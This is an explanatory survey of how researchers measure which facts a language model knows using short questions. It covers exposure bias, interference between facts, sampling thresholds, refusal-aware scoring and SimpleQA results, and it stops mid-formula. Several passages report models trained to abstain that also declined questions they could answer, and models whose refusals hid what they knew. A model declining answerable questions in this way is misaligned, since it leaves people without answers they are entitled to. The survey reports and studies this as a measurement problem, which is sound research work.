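# Short-form questions as a test of what a language model knows: exposure bias, interference between facts, and what long answers add

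## What a knowledge test measures and what can distort it

A large language model is a computer program that generates text. It learns facts about people, places and events from the vast amount of writing it is trained on. To find out which facts a model has stored, researchers usually ask it short questions and count the correct answers. They want to locate the model's knowledge boundary, which is the line between the facts it can state correctly and those it cannot, under a stated way of asking. The definition includes the way of asking because the same fact can fall on either side of the line depending on how the model is asked.

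Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) begin *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* with a model that answers "When was Einstein born?" correctly but fails to give the same date when it writes about Einstein's life. Suppose the biography contains a wrong year. The correct short answer is still good evidence that the model has stored the date, since a lucky guess at a day, a month and a year is very unlikely. The biography shows that the model does not always produce it. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues read a pair like this as a failure to retrieve something the model has stored, and two wrong answers as a gap in its knowledge. That is a sensible first reading, but two wrong answers don't prove a gap, because the model might have answered correctly if asked a third way.

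### How a model produces an answer

A language model generates an answer, such as a date, one token at a time rather than looking it up in a table. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token from the prefix, which is all the text so far, including the user's prompt and the model's own output. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. The program adds the chosen token to the prefix and runs the computation again.

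Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, write the probability of a whole answer *a*, made of *n* tokens, to a question *q* as a product:

P(a | q) = P(a₁ | q) × P(a₂ | q, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | q, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Each factor depends on the question and on the answer tokens before it. If "14 March 1879" were three tokens, each with a probability of 0.9 after the short question, the whole date would have a probability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. In a biography, the same tokens might follow two hundred words, most of them written by the model, and each factor can be different.

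The model is the same in both cases, because its parameters, the billions of numbers that training sets, stay fixed while it answers. No single parameter holds Einstein's birthday. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues review research that traces factual associations to layers in the middle of the network, which work somewhat like a memory that returns a value for a key. This research also finds that other components help retrieve the associations. So "the model has stored this fact" has a looser meaning than it would for a database. It could mean that some prefix makes the right tokens probable, or that the network's inner computations carry the information, even if the model never produces those tokens.

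### Three meanings of "the model knows this fact"

In the plainest sense, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly under one given prompt. Ordinary benchmarks use this standard, which has the advantage of being definite. It implies that the model knows Einstein's birth date when asked the short question but not when asked for a biography. A stricter standard requires more than one correct answer. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) uses the term "outward knowledge boundary" for the facts that a model gets right under every phrasing the testers try. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues write four questions about each fact, two of which reverse the direction (which band played its first show at this club, rather than where the band played its first show). They count the fact as known only if most of the gradable responses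 to each question are correct.

A more generous meaning is that the model answers correctly under some prompt. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) places a fact inside the boundary if at least one way of asking produces the right answer with a probability above a threshold, which must be higher than one half. Einstein's birth date is then inside the boundary, despite the bad biography. Because one success is enough, no number of failures can show that a fact is outside the boundary, since there is always another phrasing to try. This standard also needs a limit on what the prompt may contain, or a tester could make every fact "known" by including the answer. Calderon and colleagues deal with this by giving the model the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer would appear, and asking it either to continue the text or to answer a question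 about the missing item. If most gradable responses to either task are correct, they call the fact encoded.

They applied both standards to the same 2,150 facts. GPT-5 and Gemini-3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without intermediate reasoning, the strongest models failed the four-question standard on 26–34% of them. A tester could therefore correctly report that a model lacks about one fact in thirty or about three in ten, depending on the standard. The facts all come from Wikipedia, which developers of language models tend to favour as training text, so the 95–98% figure probably doesn't apply to obscure material from other sources.

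The third meaning is that the model holds the information internally without expressing it. Gekhman and colleagues made this measurable. For each question they collect candidate answers, correct and incorrect, and give every candidate a score. Their measure of knowledge is

K = (pairs in which the correct answer outscores the incorrect one) ÷ (all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer)

The score can be external, such as the probability that the model generates the answer or the model's response when asked whether the answer is true. It can also come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's intermediate values and estimates whether the answer is correct. If the probe ranks the candidates better than every external score does, the model holds knowledge that it does not show.

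In one example, they asked Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012, and "Volvo Buses" did not appear in 1,000 sampled answers. Pairing each of the two correct candidates with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Generation probability ranked the correct answer higher in three of them, while the probe did so in all eight and ranked "Volvo Buses" first overall.

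Across about 1,700 questions and three models, the probe beat the best outside score by an average relative margin of 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate.

Ranking a supplied answer is easier than producing one, so it is a weak form of knowing. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and used one phrasing per question. Calderon and colleagues suggest that a better prompt may bring out knowledge that seems visible only in a model's internals. If so, part of the gap would disappear under the some-prompt standard. Measuring how much would require running both tests on the same questions.

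Wang and Lu (2026), in *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models*, instead use the model's confidence to locate the boundary. They compute the entropy of the model's response, which is low when the probability sits on a few tokens and high when it is spread over many, and treat low entropy as a sign that a question lies inside the boundary. The weakness, as with the Volvo, is that a model that puts most of its probability on a wrong answer also has low entropy, so it looks much like a model that knows the right one.

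### Short questions, long answers and what disturbs them

The answer to a short-form question is a single fact, usually a name, date, number or phrase. The question must be worded so that only one answer is correct. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) would not accept "where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet", because both "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would be correct. The question had to specify "which city" or "which company".

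A long-form answer, such as the biography, runs several sentences or more and states many facts. The biography contains Einstein's birth date along with perhaps thirty other claims, and the model largely determines which claims appear.

A confound is a factor other than stored knowledge that changes the score and that a tester can mistake for a difference in knowledge. If a model gives the wrong birth year in a biography and the tester records "does not know the date", the surrounding text may be a confound. The surrounding text may also be a confound if the biography omits the birth date and the tester marks the omission as an error.

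Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on prefixes from real text and generating from prefixes the model wrote itself. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists it among the causes of false output and notes that it can do more damage as the text gets longer. For example, if the biography has already wrongly given Einstein's age at his death in 1955 as 74, a birth year of 1881 fits the prefix better than 1879 does.

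Multi-fact interference is a change in how well a model recalls one fact because other facts are stored, requested or already stated. For example, a model writing a biography of Einstein that includes his birth date and the years of his marriages, Nobel Prize and move to Princeton can give one year in place of another. This can happen even if every earlier sentence is true, which distinguishes it from the effect of an earlier mistake.

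Short questions keep both distortions small. The prefix is a question and perhaps a line of instructions, and it is almost the same for every fact in the test. The answer ends before the model has written much that could mislead it. The surrounding text is therefore unlikely to explain why two facts get different scores, which is a good reason to use short questions.

Context can still affect the answer to a short question, though. The two B58s interfered with each other although the question asked for one fact. In *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024) selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all six attempts, then changed the text in front of the question. An instruction to be factual and precise, together with one worked example, was enough to produce wrong answers to between 4% and 12% of these questions, depending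 on the model and the dataset. One model moved the Java Trench from the Indian Ocean to the Pacific. When the researchers put three wrong question-and-answer pairs in front instead, the share rose to between 11% and 24%. Because they kept only questions with a perfect record, scores could only fall, and a few of the failures may be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for the rise from the mild setting to the one with planted errors.

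Context can also help models recall facts. When Calderon and colleagues put the opening of a Wikipedia article before a question, the models produced facts that they missed without it. These openings had a median length of about 100 words. A well-written biography might likewise help a model recall a birth date, so there is no reason to assume that a long answer must hurt the recall of any particular fact.

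Short questions differ from ordinary use, in which people ask models for explanations, summaries and reports, and the model constantly works from its own earlier sentences. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gives accurate short answers also writes accurate long ones. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues have since found that a model's short and long answers can differ on the same facts. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares false-statement detectors trained on short answers with detectors trained on long ones, all using the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B. On long text, the short-answer detectors scored about 0.10 lower in AUC, a measure of how well a detector separates false from true that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfection. More short training examples did not close the gap. This result is about detectors rather than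 what the model knows, but it suggests that errors in long text have features that short answers don't reveal.

### Why the boundary matters in practice

One use of the boundary is to decide which questions a model should be trained to abstain on, by declining to answer or marking a claim as uncertain instead of guessing. Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Alignment for Honesty* that they cannot observe a model's knowledge directly, so they use the accuracy of its answers as a stand-in. In one of their methods, a single correct answer in ten samples is enough to make a question "known", whereas *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* (2025), which describes another way to train abstention, requires seven. A question with three correct answers in ten would therefore count as known under the first rule but not under the second.

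Training a model to decline questions it can't answer can also make it decline questions it can. Yang and colleagues' method with the best overall honesty score produced a model that declined about 68% of the trivia questions it still could not answer, but also about 16% of those the original model had answered correctly. Training a model to answer questions beyond its knowledge looks more harmful. They fine-tuned a comparison model on correct answers to all the training questions, including the roughly one in four that it could hardly have known. On a separate set of 1,000 easy questions, all of which the original model had answered correctly, the comparison model's accuracy dropped to 87.7%, while the models that had learned to abstain stayed around 96%. Yang and colleagues suspect that the training taught the comparison model to make things up, but they did not test that explanation separately.

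The other use is to tell missing knowledge from a failure to use stored knowledge, because the remedies differ. A model that lacks a fact should abstain or consult a source, while a model that has the fact may only need a better prompt. Simhi and colleagues tested this by adding an instruction to be factual "regardless of any issues in the text". The instruction corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors on questions the model had answered correctly before, and at most 3.2% of the errors on questions it had never answered correctly. Some of that difference follows from the definitions, since the first group consists of questions for which a prompt had already worked. Even so, a few repeated short questions can predict where prompting is worth the effort. *HACK* (2025) reports both types of error across several models and datasets, so the distinction is not limited to one system.

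Calderon and colleagues found a similar split when they let models "think", which means generating intermediate text before the final answer. In models built for this, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly recalled, and no more than a fifth of those that were not encoded. This clearly helps people who want correct answers, but it complicates measuring a knowledge boundary. The final answer now follows text the model wrote itself, so the short question is a less constant test and its score is harder to interpret.

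## Measuring the boundary with short questions

Researchers who keep to short answers mostly do so because long ones are hard to grade. A long response can contain dozens of factual claims, so Wei and colleagues limited their test to questions with a single answer to make the checking manageable. Short answers are also quick to produce and grade, so a test can include thousands of questions, which makes its score vary little between runs. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adds that short answers spare graders subjective judgements and partial credit. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) also uses short questions because they are easier to grade accurately, and it leaves open how far its advice applies to long text. Yang and colleagues chose short questions because they considered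 factual question answering the most common use of language models.

Short questions keep exposure bias and interference small, but the reasons these researchers give for using them have little to do with either effect. The survey *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* comes closer to addressing them, since it contrasts short answers, which depend on retrieving individual facts, with long ones, in which small errors spread.

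### Writing questions with one stable answer

SimpleQA, a test that Wei and colleagues built at OpenAI, has 4,326 questions. A paid annotator wrote each question, its answer, and a link to a supporting web page. The answer had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to specify the season. A second annotator then answered the question without seeing the first answer. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the supporting pages came from at least two websites.

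Some faulty questions still got through. A third annotator answered a random sample of 1,000 questions and appeared to get 56 wrong. Fifteen of those were errors by the automatic grader and thirteen were the annotator's own mistakes, which left 28 questions with a real fault. One asked about an exhibition that had displayed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce in two different years. Wei and colleagues estimated the error rate at about 3%, so even a model that knew every answer might score only 97%.

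The annotators also selected the questions for difficulty, keeping a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models, mostly versions of GPT-4, was wrong. A model that scores 40% on SimpleQA has therefore correctly answered 40% of a set that excludes the easiest questions, so the score doesn't show what share of all such facts the model knows.

Gekhman and colleagues needed far more questions than annotators could write, so they used an existing collection built from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. A template turns each fact into a question, such as "Where is Paris located?", with "France" as the answer. They removed questions for which the database listed more than one answer, but some ambiguous questions remained. The stored answer to "Where is Benedict located?" is "Hubbard County", although several American towns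 are called Benedict and a state would also be a reasonable answer. The researchers marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched the stored one. When they read 100 of the answers marked incorrect, they found that 90 were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were right but more or less specific than the stored answer.

### Prompts, samples and grades

The tester must also choose the text around the question. Gekhman and colleagues tested PaLM 2-S, a Google model that had not been trained to follow instructions, so they put four worked examples of the same type before each question. A question about someone's occupation, for instance, followed four others about occupations. Because the choice of examples affected the answers, they asked each question with ten different sets.

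The tester must also choose a temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At temperature 0 the model always gives its greedy answer. At temperature 1 the program draws tokens according to the model's own probabilities. At 0.5 it squares each probability and rescales the results so they add up to one. If the choice is between two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the chance of drawing the less likely one falls from 10% to about 1%. Ten samples at temperature 1 can therefore include answers that ten samples at 0.5 would probably miss, so a count of correct samples means little without the temperature.

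Yang and colleagues drew ten answers per question at temperature 1. Gekhman and colleagues collected one greedy answer and 16 answers sampled at temperature 0.5 for each of their ten sets of examples. That makes 170 answers per fact and more than 15 million in total, which is feasible only because the answers are short.

SimpleQA sorts answers into three grades. A correct answer contains the whole reference answer and nothing that contradicts it. An incorrect answer contradicts the reference, even if it hedges. Anything else counts as not attempted, including "I don't know". One question asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A response that names Weghorst but adds that Virgil van Dijk may have scored too is incorrect. A version of ChatGPT grades the answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 of its decisions and disagreed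 with two.

### Turning answers into labels

Yang and colleagues call the share of correct answers among the samples the expected accuracy. Their rule for labelling a question *x* is

k(x) = 1 (known) if expected accuracy ≥ τ, and k(x) = −1 (unknown) otherwise

with ten samples and a threshold τ of 0.1. They use this rule to prepare training data. When they evaluate the trained model, they instead treat a question as answerable if the original model's greedy answer was correct, which is a stricter standard for a model that often gets a question right only by sampling. One of their training methods avoids the threshold altogether. If nine samples out of ten are correct, the training data contains nine copies of the question with a correct answer and one with a refusal.

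Gekhman and colleagues divide facts into four groups based on two measures. Greedy accuracy is the share of the ten greedy answers that are correct, and sampled accuracy is the same share among the 160 sampled answers. The table gives the rule for each label and the share of facts that received it. The last column comes from a later check, in which they fine-tuned the model on 6,142 other questions and tested it on new questions they had labelled beforehand.

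| Label | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Share of facts | Correct after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 100% | any | 24% | 98.0% |
| MaybeKnown | above 0%, below 100% | any | 23% | 67.6% |
| WeaklyKnown | 0% | above 0% | 17% | 14.1% |
| Unknown | 0% | 0% | 36% | 1.8% |

The labels predicted the later answers well, which is good evidence that they reflect something more stable than the luck of one run. When Gekhman and colleagues used fewer than ten sets of examples, the fine-tuned model correctly answered more of the questions labeled unknown, which suggests that the extra prompts made the labels more accurate. However, this evidence comes from a single model, which is now old.

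*UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark of how models express uncertainty, uses a simpler version of the same idea. It counts a fact as unknown if the model never gives the right answer when asked repeatedly.

### Missed facts and lucky guesses

Any rule based on samples can miss a fact that the model sometimes recalls. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, the probability that ten independent samples are all wrong is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, in which case Yang and colleagues' rule would label the question unknown.

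The rule can also count lucky guesses as knowledge. Suppose the model doesn't know an answer but guesses correctly 5% of the time. Gekhman and colleagues draw 16 samples for each set of examples, so the probability of at least one correct answer per set is 1 − 0.95¹⁶, or about 56%. Over all 160 samples, it is above 99.9%. Because the rule requires only one correct answer, more sampling nearly eliminates missed facts, but it also classifies almost every guessable question as "known".

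The WeaklyKnown label is suspect because a question can receive it with only one correct answer in 160. Gekhman and colleagues illustrate the label with a question about what work Scott McGrew does. The model's greedy answers include "film director" and "actor", and its samples include "musician" and the correct "journalist". A model that was only guessing common occupations would produce the same list. The labels also depend on the type of question. Only about 5% of the questions asking which country something is in were Unknown, compared with 54% of those asking where someone was educated. The model probably knows more about countries, but there are also far fewer countries than schools to guess from.

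Multiple-choice questions make the problem much worse. With four options, a model that picks at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. This is a strong reason to make the model write its answer.

A higher threshold labels fewer lucky guesses as "known" but misses more facts that the model knows. The table shows the probability that a question is labeled "known" from ten independent samples. Yang and colleagues use a threshold of one, and *Hallucination reduction with CASAL* uses seven.

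| Chance that each answer is correct | At least 1 of 10 | At least 3 of 10 | At least 7 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 1% | below 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 7% | below 0.1% |
| 50% | 99.9% | 95% | 17% |
| 80% | above 99.9% | above 99.9% | 88% |

Which end of the table is better depends on the purpose. Yang and colleagues found that raising the threshold made the model decline more of the questions it couldn't answer, but also more of those it could. That might be acceptable in a medical assistant, but probably not when measuring how much a model has stored.

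Drawing more samples can reduce both errors if the threshold rises with the number of samples. Suppose a model recalls one fact 20% of the time and guesses another correctly 5% of the time. A rule that requires at least two correct answers in ten samples misses the recalled fact 38% of the time and accepts the guess 9% of the time. Requiring at least twelve in 100 samples lowers both errors to around 1% or less. If the model got both facts right equally often, counting correct answers could not distinguish recall from guessing, however many samples were drawn.

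Wrong answers that vary from sample to sample look like guesses. Yang and colleagues asked a model which conductor had married one of the subjects of the film *Hilary and Jackie*. In three samples it answered Simon Rattle, Neville Marriner and Colin Davis, but the right answer is Daniel Barenboim. Wei and colleagues tested the idea more systematically by asking each SimpleQA question 100 times. The more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. For OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of the answer roughly matched its accuracy. Models' stated confidence was less reliable because it was consistently too high.

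Wang and Lu use entropy for the same purpose, which avoids grading the answers but still requires a threshold. On three sets of answerable and unanswerable questions, their rule identified 57–78% of the unanswerable ones but was only 61–80% accurate on the answerable ones. One of the methods they compared it with reached 96–99% on the answerable questions but identified only 16–30% of the unanswerable ones. The table shows much the same trade-off. These figures are only limited evidence about stored facts, because an unanswerable question is different from one whose answer this particular model lacks.

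### When a model declines to answer

Counting correct answers understates what a model knows if the model declines to answer. A model that can recall a fact but answers "I don't know" every time gets the same label as one that never learned it.

Yang and colleagues gave Llama 2 models trivia questions, first with no special instruction and then with a sentence saying that it was fine to admit not knowing. The smallest model's accuracy fell from 69% to 45%, and it declined 37% of the questions that it had just answered correctly. The largest model's accuracy fell only from 85% to 79%. The instruction can't have removed any facts from the models, so a tester who used only the second prompt would have underestimated what both models knew and exaggerated the difference between them.

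Pan and colleagues deal with this by running the test in two passes. The model may decline questions in the first pass. In the second, they ask it the declined questions again, tell it that it must answer, and count any remaining refusal as wrong. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions in the first pass and gets 35 right, then gets ten of the other 40 right in the second. It scored 35% on the first pass, but it could answer 45 of the questions correctly.

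Some of those ten may be lucky guesses, since a second pass encourages guessing. A careful tester would therefore repeat the forced question several times and apply a threshold, as with any other answer. The forcing instruction may also change the answers themselves. Pan and colleagues compared pairs of prompts on questions that the model had answered under both. Their first-pass prompts gave the same verdict, right or wrong, more than 90% of the time, and agreement with the forced prompt was also high. Such agreement is less reassuring on a hard test. If a model gets a fifth of its answers right, two unrelated runs would agree 68% of the time by chance, mostly because both were wrong.

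The two passes also show whether a model tends to decline the questions it would get wrong. Pan and colleagues define a Refusal Index as the rank correlation between the probability that a model declines a question and the probability that it would answer it wrongly. An index of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

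One run doesn't reveal these probabilities, so they estimate the index with a statistical model. They assume that every question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to decline and one for difficulty, and that the two follow a joint bell curve with correlation ρ. The model declines when the first score passes a cutoff and errs when the second passes another. The two passes sort the questions into four groups: declined or answered, and right or wrong once the model has given an answer. Pan and colleagues find the ρ that makes the four counts most likely and convert it into a rank correlation:

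Refusal Index = (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2)

On SimpleQA, the index ranged from 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 0.52 for two Claude models, so every model had much room to improve. The index was only weakly related to accuracy. Prompts that made a model more or less cautious changed the index much less than they changed the usual scores, which suggests that caution and good judgement about what to decline are fairly separate. Training can change both, but whether abstention learned on short questions carries over to long answers is a separate question.

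The usual scores also have problems. Wei and colleagues report the share of all questions answered correctly, the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and an F-score, which is the harmonic mean of the two. If *c* is the share of all questions answered correctly and *r* the share declined, the F-score is 2c/(2 − r). Guessing raises this score on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model with an F-score of 40% would therefore gain on average by guessing whenever its answer had more than a 20% chance of being right.

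As an alternative, Wei and colleagues suggest subtracting a penalty *p* for each wrong answer. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above p/(1 + p), which is 90% for a penalty of nine. The penalty makes explicit how much an error counts, but someone has to choose it, and the ranking of models can change with that choice.

### How far wording moves the boundary

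A model's answers can change even when it doesn't refuse to answer. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, 23% of facts were classed as MaybeKnown because the greedy answer was right with some sets of four worked examples and wrong with others. The question was identical each time and greedy decoding involves no sampling, so the difference came from the examples.

Yang and colleagues saw a smaller effect on their 1,000 easy questions. When they added the sentence permitting the model to decline, its accuracy fell from 100% to 96.8%, and refusals accounted for only about half the loss. They also note that rephrasing a question can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Both effects are consistent with the errors Simhi and colleagues produced by changing the text before a question.

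*Know2Guess* (2026), a benchmark for knowledge boundaries, treats the choice of a single prompt as a confound, because the score then mixes stored knowledge with skill at following instructions. It fixes a standard prompt in advance to keep results comparable, then repeats the test with a compact prompt, one full of formatting marks, and one that forces an answer. It compares the results question by question, which matters because averages can hide changes. For example, a model could score 50% under each of two prompts by answering the same half of the questions correctly both times, or by answering one half the first time and the other half the second time. In the second case, the model can answer every question under one prompt or the other.

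Trying more prompts finds more of what the model can express, but it also gives the model more chances to guess correctly. It is therefore sensible to count a fact only if the model repeatedly answers correctly under at least one wording, and to also report how many facts pass under every wording. The difference between the two totals shows how much the boundary depends on the prompt.

Even then, a model may fail to produce some facts it has stored, like those that the probe in *Inside-Out* ranked first but the models never produced in 1,000 samples. A fact with even a 0.3% chance of appearing in each sample would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000, so a few more samples would have made little difference, though another wording might have helped. "Unknown" is best read as "not produced by these prompts in this many attempts".

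### Scores on SimpleQA

When Wei and colleagues introduced SimpleQA in 2024, models' scores varied widely. OpenAI's o1-preview scored highest, with 42.7% correct, followed by GPT-4o with 38.2%, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 8.6%. A year later, Pan and colleagues tested 16 models, whose scores ranged from 2% to 38%. The two studies' prompts encouraged different amounts of caution, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

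Much of the spread in the later results comes from refusals, as four of the models show.

| Model | Correct, of all questions | Declined | Correct, of attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 38% | 36% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 58% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 37% |

Claude Sonnet 4 declined most of the test, so GPT-4.1's score being nearly four times as high doesn't mean that it had stored nearly four times as many of these facts. Feeding Sonnet's figures into Pan and colleagues' statistical model suggests that it would have answered roughly a quarter of the questions correctly if forced to answer them all. This rough estimate depends on the bell-curve assumption, but it is much closer to GPT-4.1's score than Sonnet's actual 9% is. Sonnet's 58% accuracy on the questions it attempted isn't a fair comparison either, since it chose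 which ones to attempt and presumably chose the easier ones.

None of these models is among the leaders in late 2026, so their scores don't show whether SimpleQA still separates the best systems. Short questions in general may still do so, because GPT-5 and Gemini-3, both newer than the models in the table, failed on about three in ten facts under Calderon and colleagues' four-question standard when they answered without reasoning first.

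Faulty questions limit SimpleQA more than its size does, especially at high scores. With 4,326 questions, the margin of sampling error on a score of 50% is about 1.5 percentage points either way, and it shrinks as scores approach 100%. If two models scored 95% and 97%, the difference could come from how they answered the 3% of questions with a bad reference answer. A model could also raise its score by repeating a mistake in the answer key.

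A public test also gets easier to pass without the knowledge it is meant to measure. Wei and colleagues published their questions, so a model trained later may have seen them along with their answers. A tester can turn off web search but can't remove a question that a trained model has memorized. *Know2Guess* labels its questions by the risk that they leaked into training data and compares matched groups at high and low risk. The labels are informed guesses, and a high score on the high-risk questions doesn't prove that the model had seen them.

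## How a model's own earlier words affect its later answers

A wrong age early in a biography can lead a model to give a wrong birth year later. Short questions reduce this risk because the model writes little before it answers, but how much they help depends on how far early errors usually spread. Researchers disagreed about this before ChatGPT was released, and later experiments have settled only part of the question.

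### Learning from real text, then writing alone

In the first stage of training, a language model practises predicting each token of a real text from the real tokens before it. Training adjusts the parameters to make this loss as small as possible:

L = −Σₜ log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

Here wₜ is the token at position t in the real text, and p is the probability that the model gives it. Suppose the text gives Einstein's birth year as 1879, but the model gives 1881 a higher probability. This raises the loss, and training adjusts the parameters to make 1879 more likely. But the wrong year never enters the text, so the model predicts the next token from a prefix that contains 1879.

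When the model generates an answer, nobody corrects the prefix. The model draws each token from its own probabilities and then has to continue from it:

ŵₜ ~ p(· | ŵ₁, …, ŵₜ₋₁)

The hats mark tokens that the model generated. If it generates 1881, every later token follows a prefix that contains 1881. This difference between the two kinds of prefix is called exposure bias. *Text Generation by Learning from Demonstrations* (Pang and He, 2020) describes the worst case, in which one wrong token produces a prefix that would almost never occur in real text. The model saw few such prefixes in training, so it makes another mistake, and the prefix becomes even less like real text.

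Their remedy kept the human-written training text but gave more weight to tokens to which the model already assigned a high probability. After this training, output quality fell only slightly as the output got longer. Many developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes whole answers and receives rewards for good ones. This trains the model on its own prefixes, so the formula for L describes only part of how a current model learns.

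### The most damage an early error can do

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) borrowed a bound on this damage from imitation learning, in which a machine learns a task by copying an expert. For example, a car that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver gets no practice at returning from the edge of the road.

Let ε be the average error per step when the prefix comes from real text, and let T be the number of steps. If the model's mistakes do no further harm, the expected total is Tε. For the upper limit, the model has T opportunities to slip, each with an average probability of ε, and a slip can spoil at most T steps. Multiplying these gives

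Tε ≤ total error ≤ T²ε

The upper limit assumes that the measure of error is at least as large as a count of wrong steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the lower limit is one expected error and the upper limit, a worst case, is 100, or an error at every step. Even a model that got every token wrong after its first slip would average only about 37 errors, because the first slip often comes late or not at all.

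The table gives the expected number of errors for answers of different lengths, again with ε = 0.01.

| Tokens in the answer | Mistakes do no further harm | Every token after a slip is wrong | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |

The upper limit is always T times the lower one, where T is the number of tokens in the answer. Exposure bias therefore cannot affect a one-token answer, and it can at most triple the error in a three-token answer. This is a good theoretical reason to ask questions with short answers.

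Short answers can still be wrong, because ε itself can be large for an obscure fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) derives minimum error rates without assuming that a model works by predicting the next word. In its example, three popular models all gave the wrong title for one researcher's dissertation. A model can get such a question wrong even when the text before its answer contains no errors.

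### Do errors accumulate, or do models recover?

To see where real models fall between the two limits, Arora and colleagues measured the percentage of extra error that a model makes when it continues from its own text:

Excess error = 100 × (R − Tε) ÷ Tε

In one experiment, a small version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters continued 20,000 openings from Wikipedia articles, each 50 tokens long. The model's total error on its own prefixes grew faster than the length of the text. It exceeded proportional growth by 61% with greedy decoding and 39% with ordinary sampling.

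That effect is real but far below the upper limit, which would allow an excess of 49,900% for a text of 500 tokens. "Error" here means the gap between the model's probabilities and those of a second GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia, which stood in for the true distribution of text. Nobody checked whether the sentences were true, and the second model may itself be unreliable on prefixes unlike Wikipedia.

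The measure suits distillation better, because the large model is the standard that the small model learns to imitate. *DistillLens* (2026) uses a version of the measure for distillation. *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) makes a similar comparison for a model that handles both images and text. The gap between that model's error on real prefixes and its error on prefixes it generated widens as the response gets longer.

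He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery*, had taken the opposite view. They reasoned that if exposure bias is serious, a model should write much better after a real prefix than after one it wrote itself. They trained a model on Wikipedia articles and had it continue from real text, its own text, real text with the words shuffled, and random words. They saw no clear difference between its continuations of real text and of its own text. Even after shuffled text, the model soon wrote fairly good sentences again.

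They divided the score for text that followed real prefixes by the score for text that followed the model's own. A ratio above 1 means real prefixes help. The ratio stayed between 0.998 and 1.010 across several measures of quality and variety, with prefixes of 20 to 100 words. Another ratio, based directly on next-word predictions, stayed below 1.03. He and colleagues suggest that the model's ability to recover from bad prefixes counteracts exposure bias.

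Part of the disagreement probably comes from the measures. Arora and colleagues add up an error that has no upper limit at each step, so a few tokens to which the model gave almost no probability can dominate the total. By contrast, He and colleagues look at short continuations and use measures that have an upper limit.

Their quality scores also depend mostly on whether the model uses the right kind of wording. In one sample, the model wrote that Frank Headlam, an air force officer, instructed at "Moth City" and flew Japanese Zero fighters just after the war. The sentence is fluent but looks invented, so the model's recovery of its style is little evidence that it had also recovered the facts.

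### Why errors don't simply multiply

A simpler argument predicts that long texts are likely to contain errors even without exposure bias. If every token has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance that a 100-token text contains no errors is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Under this assumption, longer texts contain more errors only because they contain more tokens, so a date in the middle of a biography would be as likely to be correct as the same date given alone.

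Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that all tokens carry the same risk. They cite research in which only about 9% of tokens depended much on distant context, while grammar and nearby words largely settled the rest. They propose separate error rates for *k* key tokens and the other *n* − *k*:

P(no error) ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_other)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

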